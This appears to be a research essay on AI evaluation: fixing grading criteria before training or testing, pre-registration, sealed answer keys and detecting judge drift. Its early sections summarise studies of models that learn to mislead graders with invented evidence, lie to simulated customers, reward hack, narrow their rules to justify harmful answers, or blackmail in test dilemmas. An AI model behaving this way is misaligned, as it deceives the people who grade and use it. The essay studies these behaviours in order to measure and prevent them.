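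*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose responses increasingly included claims of satisfying the rubric, even when they left out the derivation or explanation it required. In one example, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.40 once the judge had to cite evidence from the response for its verdicts.

People can be persuaded too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The rewards imitated human judgement. For example, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators tended to rely on a few simple tests of their own. The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

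Training raised people's approval of the answers by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward, and of the programs by 14.3 points. Correctness barely improved. With a reward designed for the question task, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read.

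The evaluators only had to decide whether an answer was correct, so their rule stayed the same throughout. The trained policy misled them about the facts, not about what the rule meant. With a vaguer rule, a policy could do either, but Wen and colleagues didn't test one. Their result shows that a policy can learn to persuade people who never graded it during training.

### Judging with hindsight

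Delaying a verdict can improve training if the grader uses the time to learn more. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants in a simulated marketplace. The assistant knew the features of three products, while the customer, played by a larger language model, had to ask about them. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 would score 0.8.

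When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but the average value of their decisions fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when none did. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the assistant, both satisfaction and value rose, and the assistant said that no product met the requirement.

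The customer wanted the same thing in both versions, and hindsight only revealed whether the customer had got it. Liang and colleagues explain that hindsight works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's claims about the product, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting them. A grader who revises a rule because of what an answer says loses this protection, since the answer then influences both the standard and the verdict.

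### Does breaking one rule weaken the others?

A policy that learns to get around one rule might also start to disregard others. Researchers have tested this mainly with reward hacking, and the results depend on how the model learned to hack. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in programming. The model gave no misaligned answers on the study's main test, although an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), where models learned to hack through reinforcement learning, misalignment clearly rose once the hacking began, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

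The instructions a model gets before it acts also affect what it learns. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. They found that telling a model in its training prompts that hacking was acceptable changed how the hacking generalised. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has since used it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that hacked under such prompts ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack.

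Other experiments suggest that the habit becomes tied to the permission. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole almost 100% of the time with an inoculation prompt and almost never once the researchers removed it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of hacking and found that prompts encouraging hacking protected the models much better than unrelated instructions did, so the meaning of the prompt seems to matter.

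The protection has limits. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work that found only partial protection in reinforcement learning, and other work that attributes some of the effect to having any fixed prompt during training. *Shallow Beliefs* trained models on documents that said hacking was acceptable. The models adopted the belief and defended it in debate, but this didn't prevent the wider misalignment.

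Inoculation prompts change what the model is permitted to do, while training still rewards the same behaviour. If giving permission beforehand limits the damage, rewarding behaviour that the prompt prohibits may do more damage. A grader does this when they read an answer that breaks a rule in the prompt and then relax the rule to reward it. This is an inference, because none of these experiments included a grader who changed the rules.

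The most relevant evidence on written rules comes from *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studied models that had learned a set of rules as part of their character and were then rewarded for answering harmful requests. The models retained their rules but argued that the rules didn't cover the request. gpt-oss-20b, an open model without this character training, often gave no justification.

The damage was also fairly limited. After this training, gpt-oss-20b lied more often on a separate test, but the character-trained models lied barely more often than before. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for hacking programming tasks and then tested them on School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 collection of short text tasks. The character-trained models hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b, but character training may have made their rule-breaking harder to monitor.

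These experiments show that rewards can teach a model to read its rules narrowly and that reward hacking can spread to other kinds of bad behaviour. The idea that reinterpreting rules after the fact would teach models to disregard written rules in general is still a conjecture. The models in *It's Just a Small Weapon* earned rewards for plainly breaking a rule, but a model whose grader settles ambiguous cases in good faith may learn nothing worse than how the grader decides those cases.

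Explaining the reasons for a rule might help a model keep to it when the rewards are unclear. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by misbehaving, for example by blackmailing someone. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced this to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well.

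That supports giving models explanations, which a reward can't provide. But Kutasov and colleagues used example answers in this comparison, not a grader's verdicts, and nobody reinterpreted the standard. They also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack in training that encourages it. To prevent that, they say, developers need to find a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution. Rewards are harder to keep consistent when a grader departs from the text without saying so.

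### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have trained two copies of a model identically, except that one copy's grader reinterpreted the rules after reading the answers. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a related experiment, though without a grader who changes the rules. It would train a model to follow rules of conduct and to pursue goals, in either order, and then measure how often the model broke a rule as the stakes rose.

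A direct test could start with an open model and a written rule such as the one about sources. Some training questions should have a clear answer, so that a program can check whether the model obeyed the rule, and others should be ambiguous. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a way to find ambiguous cases by applying several methods of legal interpretation to the same rule and choosing the cases where the verdicts differ most.

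Two copies would be enough to detect a difference, but two more would help to explain it:

| Copy | How the grader applies the rule |
|---|---|
| Frozen | Settles its reading on practice answers before training and keeps it |
| Reinterpreted | Reads each batch of rollouts, revises its reading, then scores the same batch |
| Random | Uses the frozen reading but changes as many verdicts as the reinterpreting grader did, at random |
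| Final reading | Uses the reinterpreting grader's last reading from the start |

All four would use the same training questions, random seeds and number of steps. If the reinterpreted copy behaved like the random one, the changing verdicts would have acted only as noise. If it behaved like the copy with the final reading, the new rule's content would have mattered, but not its timing. Timing can matter, at least when systems revise their rubrics during training. In *MetaRubric* (2026), using the final rubric alone didn't match the results of revising it during training. If the reinterpreted copy made more excuses than the other three, it would have learned that persuading the grader earns reward.

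To test whether any disregard for rules had spread, the researchers would give every copy new written rules that weren't used in training and an incentive to break them. They would measure how often each copy broke these rules and how often it narrowed their meaning in its reasoning. Suppose the frozen copy broke 10% of the new rules and the reinterpreted copy broke 15%. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the usual 5% level would take about 700 test prompts per copy. It would also take several training runs of each kind (Zhang used five), because two runs with the same grader can turn out differently.

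The researchers should also vary what the policy sees. One version would include the rule in every prompt, and another would include it only in the grader's instructions, so the policy couldn't compare the written rule with its rewards. If reinterpretation teaches the policy to disregard written rules, the harm should be greater when the policy can see the rule. A third version would add each new interpretation of the rule to the prompt before the next batch. If the results on inoculation carry over, knowing the new interpretation in advance should make the policy less likely to break other rules.

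## Has fixing criteria in advance worked where it has been tried?

Nobody has run that test on a model in training, but there is plenty of evidence from medicine and psychology on freezing a study's criteria.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered the main outcome of every later trial in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000. Twelve of the later trials still found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, and without the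 registry researchers could have presented that measure as the main one.

Even registered trials often depart from their plans. In late 2015, Ben Goldacre's COMPare project checked the registered plan of every trial published in five leading medical journals over about six weeks against the published report. In 58 of the 67 trials, it found enough discrepancies to send the journal a correction letter. The journals published 23 of the letters.

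In psychology, the largest difference appears in registered reports, where a journal accepts a study before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, found that the data supported the first hypothesis tested in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, which might have made positive results less likely, but even among the 30 that didn't, only half had positive results.

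Ordinary pre-registration has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (Van den Akker et al., 2024) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't pre-registered. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, but they didn't have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro cites this comparison as part of the evidence that pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, although it found neither.

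Researchers may be departing from their plans without saying so. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its departures and nine disclosed none. The departures mostly concerned sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis.

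None of these comparisons assigned studies to registration at random. Researchers who choose to register may be more careful than their colleagues, or may register the studies whose results they are least sure of. The heart trials are less open to this objection because all the later ones were registered, but ordinary care for heart patients also improved, among other changes, which left new treatments less room to help. Fewer positive results also don't prove greater accuracy, since a study can miss a real effect.

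The gap between registered reports and ordinary pre-registration suggests that much of the benefit comes from having referees review the plan and a journal promise to publish the results. AI researchers have so far mostly used ordinary pre-registration, the weaker form.

### What an AI researcher would write down

Vaccaro proposes a pre-registration template for experiments on AI agents, with these fields:

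| Field | What the researcher commits to or discloses |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact name and version; the access date for models used over the internet, or the exact file for downloadable ones |
| Settings | Sampling settings, random seeds, and limits on tokens, time and retries |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word, and the source of any documents the model can look up |
| Development history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
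| Analysis | Which analyses test a hypothesis and which explore; the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |
| Judge | The judge's prompt and model version, and what happens when judges disagree or refuse |
| Exclusions | How to treat malformed, refused or filtered responses |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt variant and range of settings to be tried, with a promise to report them all |
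| Staged designs | Rules for adapting the study, such as using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90% |
| Sharing and attestation | Where outputs and code will go, and a statement that data collection hasn't begun |

The development history is the most unusual field. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one has done nothing wrong, but may have picked the prompt that gave the expected result, and readers should know that. Registering the judge would stop a team from switching to a more lenient one, but none of the fields Vaccaro describes requires testing whether the judge follows its prompt.

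Templates like this suit experiments with a hypothesis. Many machine learning projects only aim to predict something as accurately as possible, and the researchers don't know in advance which kind of model will work. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Jessica Hullman describes a two-part protocol that she and four colleagues designed for these projects. Before training, researchers specify what they are predicting, the variables, how they will build and transform the dataset, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. After training, but before they open the test data, they record the prediction method and how they trained it.

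The measure of success belongs in the first part because the conclusion can depend on it. Hullman gives the example of predicting how often people will repost a social media message. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few messages get that many. A model that predicts the exact number explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who chose between these tasks after seeing both results could call reposts either highly predictable or mostly unpredictable.

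Hullman and her colleagues watched six doctoral students use the protocol to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to specify how they would measure success and transform the data. Just after explaining why pre-registration matters, the researchers asked the students what they would have done after a disappointing test score. Three described steps that could have made the reported score misleading, such as adjusting the model and trying the test data again.

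### Objections and replies

A common complaint is that registration slows research down. Gundersen agrees that registered reports do, since researchers must wait for referees before they start, and a new idea may no longer be new by the time they finish. Ordinary pre-registration avoids this wait because it needs no referee. In one of the AI studies below, the author recorded some rules only two or three minutes before the runs or calculations that tested them.

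Another worry is that fixed plans leave no room for unexpected findings. One of Hullman's students realised that some earlier work on the behaviour of language models would have been hard to register because it had no hypothesis. Vaccaro and Gundersen agree that such work shouldn't need a plan. Vaccaro asks only that researchers label it as exploratory and, where it matters, confirm the result in a second, registered study. Gundersen also argues that AI is experimental enough to benefit from registration, citing a survey in which 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental.

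A plan can also be too vague to constrain anyone, as the students' trial and the badge-winning psychology studies suggest. Vaccaro addresses this by requiring exact text and version numbers. A stricter approach is to freeze the program that computes the result, which leaves nothing to interpret when the program is run.

Pre-registration cannot easily stop researchers from running the experiment first and registering the version that worked. Vaccaro replies that if researchers had to report how they developed the experiment, they would have to lie about earlier runs rather than just leave them out, which is riskier, especially if others can inspect the raw outputs. Hullman concedes that pre-registration still depends on researchers being honest.

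Any single plan is somewhat arbitrary when thousands of others would have been reasonable, as Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring showed. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of reasonable plans and a rule for combining their results.

### A safety study that registered the wrong questions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models behave less safely inside a scaffold, software that makes a model work in steps, check its answers or split up a task. The study publicly registered its hypotheses and scoring rules and analysed 60,112 responses from six models on four safety benchmarks.

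Fixing the scoring method in advance mattered. Gringras had pre-registered a language model as the judge for a benchmark that measures whether models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Scoring with a simpler program that looks for typical refusal words would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In the study's log of deviations, Gringras writes that the judge is "now used as pre-registered", which suggests that an earlier version of the analysis used something else and that Gringras changed it to match the plan.

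Gringras had also decided beforehand that a difference of less than two percentage points would count as negligible. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within that margin. If the margin had not been fixed in advance, a researcher could have described the same result as harm or as no effect. The third scaffold, which splits each question into parts, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

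But the registered questions about sycophancy tested factual knowledge instead, such as whether the model uses a mechanism called self-attention. Gringras noticed this after data collection had begun, registered an addendum with proper sycophancy questions, and kept the old ones as a check on factual recall. The change corrected a mistake, and a team that refused to change its frozen criteria would have published a measure of factual recall as a sycophancy score.

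The log has nine entries, four of which Gringras marks as resolved. According to the other five, Gringras used a different statistical model, ran far fewer alternative analyses than planned, added a sixth model, limited the main analysis to short prompts, and mistakenly gave the scaffolded models half the planned output length. Gringras also registered a second experiment with fresh questions, but reused 600 from the first and left out the registered statistical tests. Unlike many of the psychologists whose studies won badges, Gringras disclosed these departures, so readers can judge how much they matter.

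### An electricity forecast with 44 amendments

In Australia's electricity market, prices sometimes jump within minutes. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model that reads the market operator's notices could help predict these jumps. They froze their plan on 13 October 2026, before fitting any forecasting model. They made 44 dated amendments over the next five days, froze the plan again on 18 October and opened the test data once, on 20 October.

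The team made many of the amendments after seeing results on older data that it was using for development. Some fixed programming errors, and others settled details that the first plan had left open, such as the number of random seeds. The most important one added the hypothesis that the notices improve forecasts for the next 24 hours, because they had seemed to do so on the older data.

The final freeze kept the team from presenting this promising signal as a finding. On the older data, the notices had reduced forecasting error by 1.65% compared with a similar model that didn't use them. On the test data the reduction was 0.37%, with a plausible range from 9.74% worse to 1.39% better, so the team reported an inconclusive result. The test period had only five price spikes, compared with the 20 to 34 the team had projected, and freezing the plan couldn't make up for having too little data.

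The team had even fixed some of the paper's wording in advance. If one part of the error shrank more than another part improved, the team had to state that the gain came mainly from adjusting the model's overall confidence and could not be credited to the notices. This condition was met, but so narrowly that grouping the forecasts differently reversed the result. The team included the required statement, then explained that the data didn't clearly settle the question. Fixing the wording in advance stops researchers from choosing the more flattering explanation, but it can also commit them to one the evidence barely supports.

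Outsiders can't verify when the plan was frozen. The team stored it on its own machines and published hashes, which are short codes calculated from the files. The hashes can show that the files haven't changed since the hashes were computed, but not when that was. All five spikes had also happened, and the prices were public, before the first freeze. The team says that neither the first author nor the software had read any prices from the test period, but its own records are the only evidence for this.

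### A robotics study with a rewritten history

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested claims about a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. Singh recorded 35 decision rules in git, which keeps a dated history of changes to files. By Singh's calculation, 34 of the rules appeared there between two minutes and about five days before the relevant data. The other appeared 2.9 hours after its runs had finished, so Singh withdrew the claim to have pre-registered it but kept the rule in the table.

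Singh had to accept some unwelcome verdicts under the rules. The simulator produces estimates of its own uncertainty, and Singh tested whether rescaling them would make them accurate on new recordings. The rescaling failed under the registered rule because it worked in only 72 of 180 separate checks. When the same data were pooled, though, coverage was 67%, close to the target of 68%. A researcher choosing between the two results afterwards could easily have announced a success, but Singh reported both and let the verdict stand.

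Singh later rewrote the git history, which changed the identifiers of two of the recorded rules, and had to find them by their titles. Nothing suggests that the rules themselves changed. But git normally takes its dates from the user's own computer, and anyone who can rewrite a history can also change its contents. A private git record mainly keeps careful researchers from misremembering what they decided. To convince a sceptic, they need a copy with a date they can't alter, such as the one Gringras placed on a public registry.

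### How rare is registration in AI?

Gringras calls pre-registration virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation, and data in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) seem to confirm this. *Evaluation Cards* combines public information on 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results into standard records. Each record has a field for a link to a pre-registration, and this field is filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks.

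Some benchmark designs may have been registered without appearing in these records, which come largely from automatic collection of published material. That material tends to describe the finished benchmark rather than the decisions behind it. A field for whether the benchmark is still maintained, which developers fill in voluntarily, is also at 0.0%, although many of the benchmarks clearly are maintained. Still, someone using these records to judge a score would find no registered plan to compare it with.

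### Grading answers that haven't been published

Another approach is to set a test whose answers aren't available when the rules are written, such as a forecasting question, where the answer doesn't exist yet. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that the electricity price will jump tomorrow. Lin and colleagues used a common measure called the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for a jump and 0 for none. Lower is better. The model scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the price jumps and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the model averages 0.21, whereas exaggerating its confidence by always forecasting 100% would give it a worse average of 0.30.

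Price data determine the outcome, but someone still has to define what counts as a spike. If the price jumps, dips for five minutes and jumps again, that could be one spike or two. Lin and colleagues count it as one, because their rule requires three normal five-minute prices before a new spike can begin. They had planned to forecast a future period, which would have removed any doubt about what they had already seen, but they switched to past data to meet a deadline.

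*First Proof* (2026) did something similar in mathematics with unpublished proofs. It set ten questions that had come up in its authors' own research, and the authors posted the answers online in encrypted form. Once they release the key, anyone can check that the answers haven't changed. The answers were secret but already known to the authors, who had solved every problem. That first round had no formal grading, and *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes it as an experiment that informed the design of a proper benchmark.

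A sealed proof can't serve as an ordinary answer key, because a correct proof may take a different route. The organisers therefore paid experts to referee the second batch. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the referees accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, which is the standard many journals use. Some proofs fell so close to that line that the best system's score was given as "six or seven" out of ten. The standard left room for this one-point difference even though nobody had tampered with the problems or the answers.

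For the third batch, released in October 2026, thirty experts reviewed the proofs without knowing which system had written them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that they scored correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately. The paper advises against combining the two batches into one success rate because the problems and the rubric had both changed.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the third batch's correctness scores, which ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. ProofCouncil got nine problems right, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege declined to answer five problems and received zero for each. Since scores could go below zero, a system could do better by declining than by submitting a bad proof. The counts of correct answers don't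 reflect this difference, because they treat a refusal and a wrong proof alike.

The same paper reports a test of its own system on these problems, in which a language model compared the system's results with the published answers. The paper notes that this checks only the system's conclusions, not whether its proofs are correct.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős problems, picked the ones he considered significant and difficult. The people who set the test didn't know whether each statement was true, so a model can earn the point by proving or disproving it.

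The grader is a program. Each problem is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and the model must submit its proof in Lean too. The program accepts any valid proof, however unexpected. There are no borderline cases, and a confident explanation doesn't affect the result.

The translation of each problem into Lean could still contain errors. If a translation leaves out a condition, a model could prove the wrong statement and still pass. Epoch AI took 50 of the translations from Google's collection of formal conjectures and had an AI system write the other 18. They passed an initial review, but Epoch AI was still looking for experts to check them when it published the first scores. Any correction after that would change the criteria with the outcome already known.

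The test is also stricter than ordinary mathematics because it requires a proof in Lean, so a model could solve a problem in the usual sense and still fail. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because nobody had yet put an important earlier theorem into Lean.

Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the others solved none. Epoch AI then ran GPT-6 Astra many more times with larger budgets and different setups, and the model solved three more problems. Counting every problem solved at least once would have raised its score to 7%. Epoch AI published these solutions but left the score at 3%, because the extra attempts hadn't followed the fixed protocol and had raised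 the cost from about $20,000 to more than $220,000.

The selection of problems may disadvantage older models. Bloom estimated that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of similar quality by August, and none of those could be included because they were no longer open. Some older models may therefore have scored zero because problems that AI systems of their generation could solve were excluded.

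A test like this is also useful only for a limited time, because later models may learn published solutions in training. Epoch AI plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest, so the set of usable problems will shrink as mathematicians and AI systems solve them.

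## How can criteria be corrected without losing the benefit of fixing them?

Almost any set of criteria contains mistakes. A maintainer who refuses to fix them keeps publishing wrong scores, as Gringras would have done by leaving factual questions in a test of sycophancy. But fixing them after seeing the scores can bring back the bias that freezing prevents. Several procedures reduce that risk, though they take some time or money.

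### Recording changes and rescoring models

Version numbers and a public change log take little effort to maintain. Readers can use the version number to check whether two scores come from the same criteria. The log should give the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change, and whether the person who proposed it had seen the scores. This prevents silent edits, but bad edits can still get through, and the log only helps if somebody reads it.

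A proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund gives a small example. It seeks funding for PRML, software for recording evaluation criteria before a test. The developer had set a deadline of 1 December 2026 for other software to adopt PRML. On 29 August the developer logged two changes, which moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and let a paid contract count as success. Both changes make the target easier to reach. Outsiders can't check the developer's claim that an internal record already contained them, but anyone can still hold the project to its original target.

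Scoring every model on both versions of a benchmark shows how much of a change in scores comes from the new criteria. Suppose last year's model scored 66% on version 1 and this year's model scores 71% on version 2. If last year's model gets 70% on version 2, only one of the five points comes from a better model. Maintainers can easily regrade saved outputs if only the answer key changes, but if the wording of a question changes, every model has to answer it again, and developers may have withdrawn the older models.

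### Checking passes and hiding names

Auditing only the failures pushes scores too high, but rereading every pass takes a lot of work, so a compromise is to reread a random sample of passes. In the earlier example of 500 answers, the grader passed 330, of which 15 were wrong. An auditor who rereads 100 random passes will find four or five wrong ones on average and can estimate the total at about 15, with a standard error of about six. Subtracting 15 from the 365 points left by the failure-only audit gives the true score of 350, or 70%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. The sample doesn't show which of the other passes were wrong, so the auditor can correct the overall score but not every item.

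Adjudicators of disputed items should not know which model gave an answer or whom a change would favour. Hiding the models' names helps, but it is better to show adjudicators the question, the reference material and the competing answers in random order, without indicating which answer is in the key. Maintainers can also mix in undisputed items. If the adjudicators want to change many of those as well, they are probably too eager to find faults.

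Keeping adjudicators blind to the results takes extra staff, because someone who knows the results has to prepare the material. It also works better for short answers than for essays, where an expert may recognise a model's style. If a developer has complained in public, the adjudicators may already know whose score is at stake.

### Agreeing on the procedure first

Maintainers can decide how to handle complaints before they know who will complain. They need to settle who decides, what happens to ambiguous items, how long an appeal may take and which scores a change will affect. Otherwise they could treat one developer's complaint more strictly than another's.

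The discussion of *ERC-8412* shows how hard it is to write such a procedure without gaps. *ERC-8412* is a draft standard for customers who pay AI agents for work. It is written for Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared public record that no single user can rewrite. The customer registers the acceptance criteria before the work arrives, and a program later rejects a "satisfied" verdict if the reviewer marked a required criterion as unmet. A reader of the draft found that the program could, at the exact moment of the deadline, record a case as expired and then replace that with another verdict. The designers fixed this, but the same reader then found a combination of results for which the program would accept no verdict.

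Deadlines can also cut off appeals. One participant in the discussion cited this year's disputes on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The median time from first dispute to resolution was 3.3 hours, but it was 88.5 hours when a second dispute led to a vote. About 12% of the disputed questions drew two or more disputes, so a deadline that suits the typical case would pass before many of the difficult ones were resolved.

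Applying revised criteria only to later runs removes much of the temptation to change them to raise a disappointing score, because the published score doesn't change. AMARIS applies revisions this way by default during training. In a benchmark, however, the old scores keep their known errors, and readers can't compare them fairly with new ones. Maintainers can avoid this by publishing the corrected score beside the original.

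### Proving when the criteria were written

A maintainer can prove that an answer key existed before a test without revealing the answers early. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, but changing one word in it, such as "nausea" to "headache", produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code. The maintainer publishes the key's code before the test and the key itself afterwards. Anyone can then run the function on the key and check that the codes match.

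If an answer is easy to guess, someone could find it by hashing a list of common side effects and checking which one matches the published hash. Adding a long random string to each answer before hashing it prevents this. The maintainer can then reveal one disputed answer and its string while keeping the rest of the key secret.

The hash alone doesn't show when it was made, which was the weakness in Lin and colleagues' electricity study. PRML addresses this by having an independent authority sign the hash with the date and time, while *ERC-8412* relies on the order of entries in the blockchain.

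Like other forms of pre-registration, a dated hash can't stop a team from running the test before committing to the criteria. According to the Manifund proposal, the missing link between the hash and the test run is PRML's main technical gap. A team could also hash five rubrics and reveal only the one that gave the best score, unless a public registry lists all five. And a hash can be valid even if the answer key is bad.

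PRML's developer also read 29 case studies published by a Singaporean programme for testing AI systems, and could work out the pass/fail rule in only three. For the rest, stating the rule would be a more useful first step than hashing it. One assurance firm told the developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, so clients who trust the firm may not need a hash.

### Has the judge changed, or the model?

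Scores can also change without any edit to the criteria if a provider changes the judge model. Regrading a fixed set of answers under the same criteria can reveal this, because a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turned this idea into a continuous test for companies that use a judge to monitor an AI product. Li set aside 200 answers that people had already scored. For every five new answers from the product, the judge regrades one of the 200, chosen at random. The method then compares the gap between the judge's score and the human score with the original judge's average gap.

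An ordinary significance test works badly here because every repetition is another chance of a false alarm. When Li repeated a standard test at the 5% level after each regraded answer, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Li's method works more like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. Each regraded answer multiplies the gambler's money by:

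1 + λ(q − g)

Here q is the original judge's average gap, g is the new gap, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler chooses before seeing g. Both gaps range from 0 to 1. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance of reaching $100 is then at most 1 in 100, however long the betting continues.

Li's first dataset has scores for five qualities of an assistant's answers, such as helpfulness and correctness. Each quality needs two bets, one that the judge has become stricter and one that it has become more lenient. With ten bets and an alarm when any of them reaches $100, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

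In one experiment, Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its helpfulness scores by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaps can be positive or negative, so Li's rescaling halves this to 0.076. If λ is 1 and every regraded answer shows this shift, the money grows by 7.6% with each one and passes $100 after 63 regraded answers, or about 315 new answers from the product. The median delay in Li's runs was 370.

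A second alarm watches for a fall in the product's own scores. The method blames the judge if the judge's alarm comes first, or no more than a set number of answers after the product's alarm. With that limit at 300, Li's method gave the right explanation in most runs:

| What changed | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| The product got worse | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
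| A more lenient model replaced the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge got a stricter prompt, with or without a worse product | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The stricter prompt is the harder test of whether the method can distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product, because it also lowered the product's scores. The lenient model raised them, so it could not have set off an alarm triggered only by falling scores. When the judge and the product both change, the method reports only the change in the judge, and the company has to investigate the product separately.

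The fixed set has to be fairly large. When it had 50 answers and one was regraded for every 20 new ones, Li detected the lenient model in only 7% of runs. The full version cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge grade every answer, although most of that went to monitoring the product.

A stable average can also hide changes to individual scores. The lenient model's average score for correctness was just 0.008 lower than the original judge's, but the two gave the same score to only 70% of the answers. Benchmark maintainers should therefore compare individual verdicts as well, and run the original judge twice at the start to learn how often its verdicts change by chance. If they check the judge only once before each release, they don't need the betting scheme, since they can regrade all 200 answers together.

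### What courts do with new readings

Courts have long had to decide whether a new reading of a rule should apply to past conduct. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that law is meant to guide conduct, and people can't follow a rule that doesn't exist yet. But he accepted some retroactive laws. For example, if a law required an official stamp on every marriage certificate but the state failed to print the stamps, a later law could make the marriages valid.

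Courts regularly apply new interpretations of law to past conduct, because disputes reach them only after people have acted. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that once it applies a reading of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must use that reading in every case still open, even for events before the ruling. But the Court has refused to allow this when criminal defendants could not have foreseen the new reading. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), it overturned the convictions of protesters who had refused to leave a lunch counter. South Carolina's highest court had upheld the convictions by applying a law against entering property after a warning to people who stayed after being told to leave.

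A benchmark could follow a similar rule by applying corrections and foreseeable clarifications to every model, including those already tested, and leaving any change of standard for the next version. The comparison is imperfect because Fuller wanted to protect people who plan their lives around the law, while a benchmark mainly serves its readers, who may want old models graded by the best available key. Fuller's objection is stronger when a developer has built a product to meet published criteria.

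*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* argues that training from written principles lacks many of the safeguards that courts have. Courts follow earlier rulings and can consult records of what legislators intended. Benchmark maintainers could keep similar records by noting why they wrote each item and how they resolved each ambiguity. These notes would later help them tell whether a change corrects an item or clarifies it.

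The same study measured how much judges disagree without such help. Five open models decided whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. For 20 of the rules, the judges failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. On the five rules with the most disagreement, telling all the judges to use the same method of interpretation usually helped them agree.

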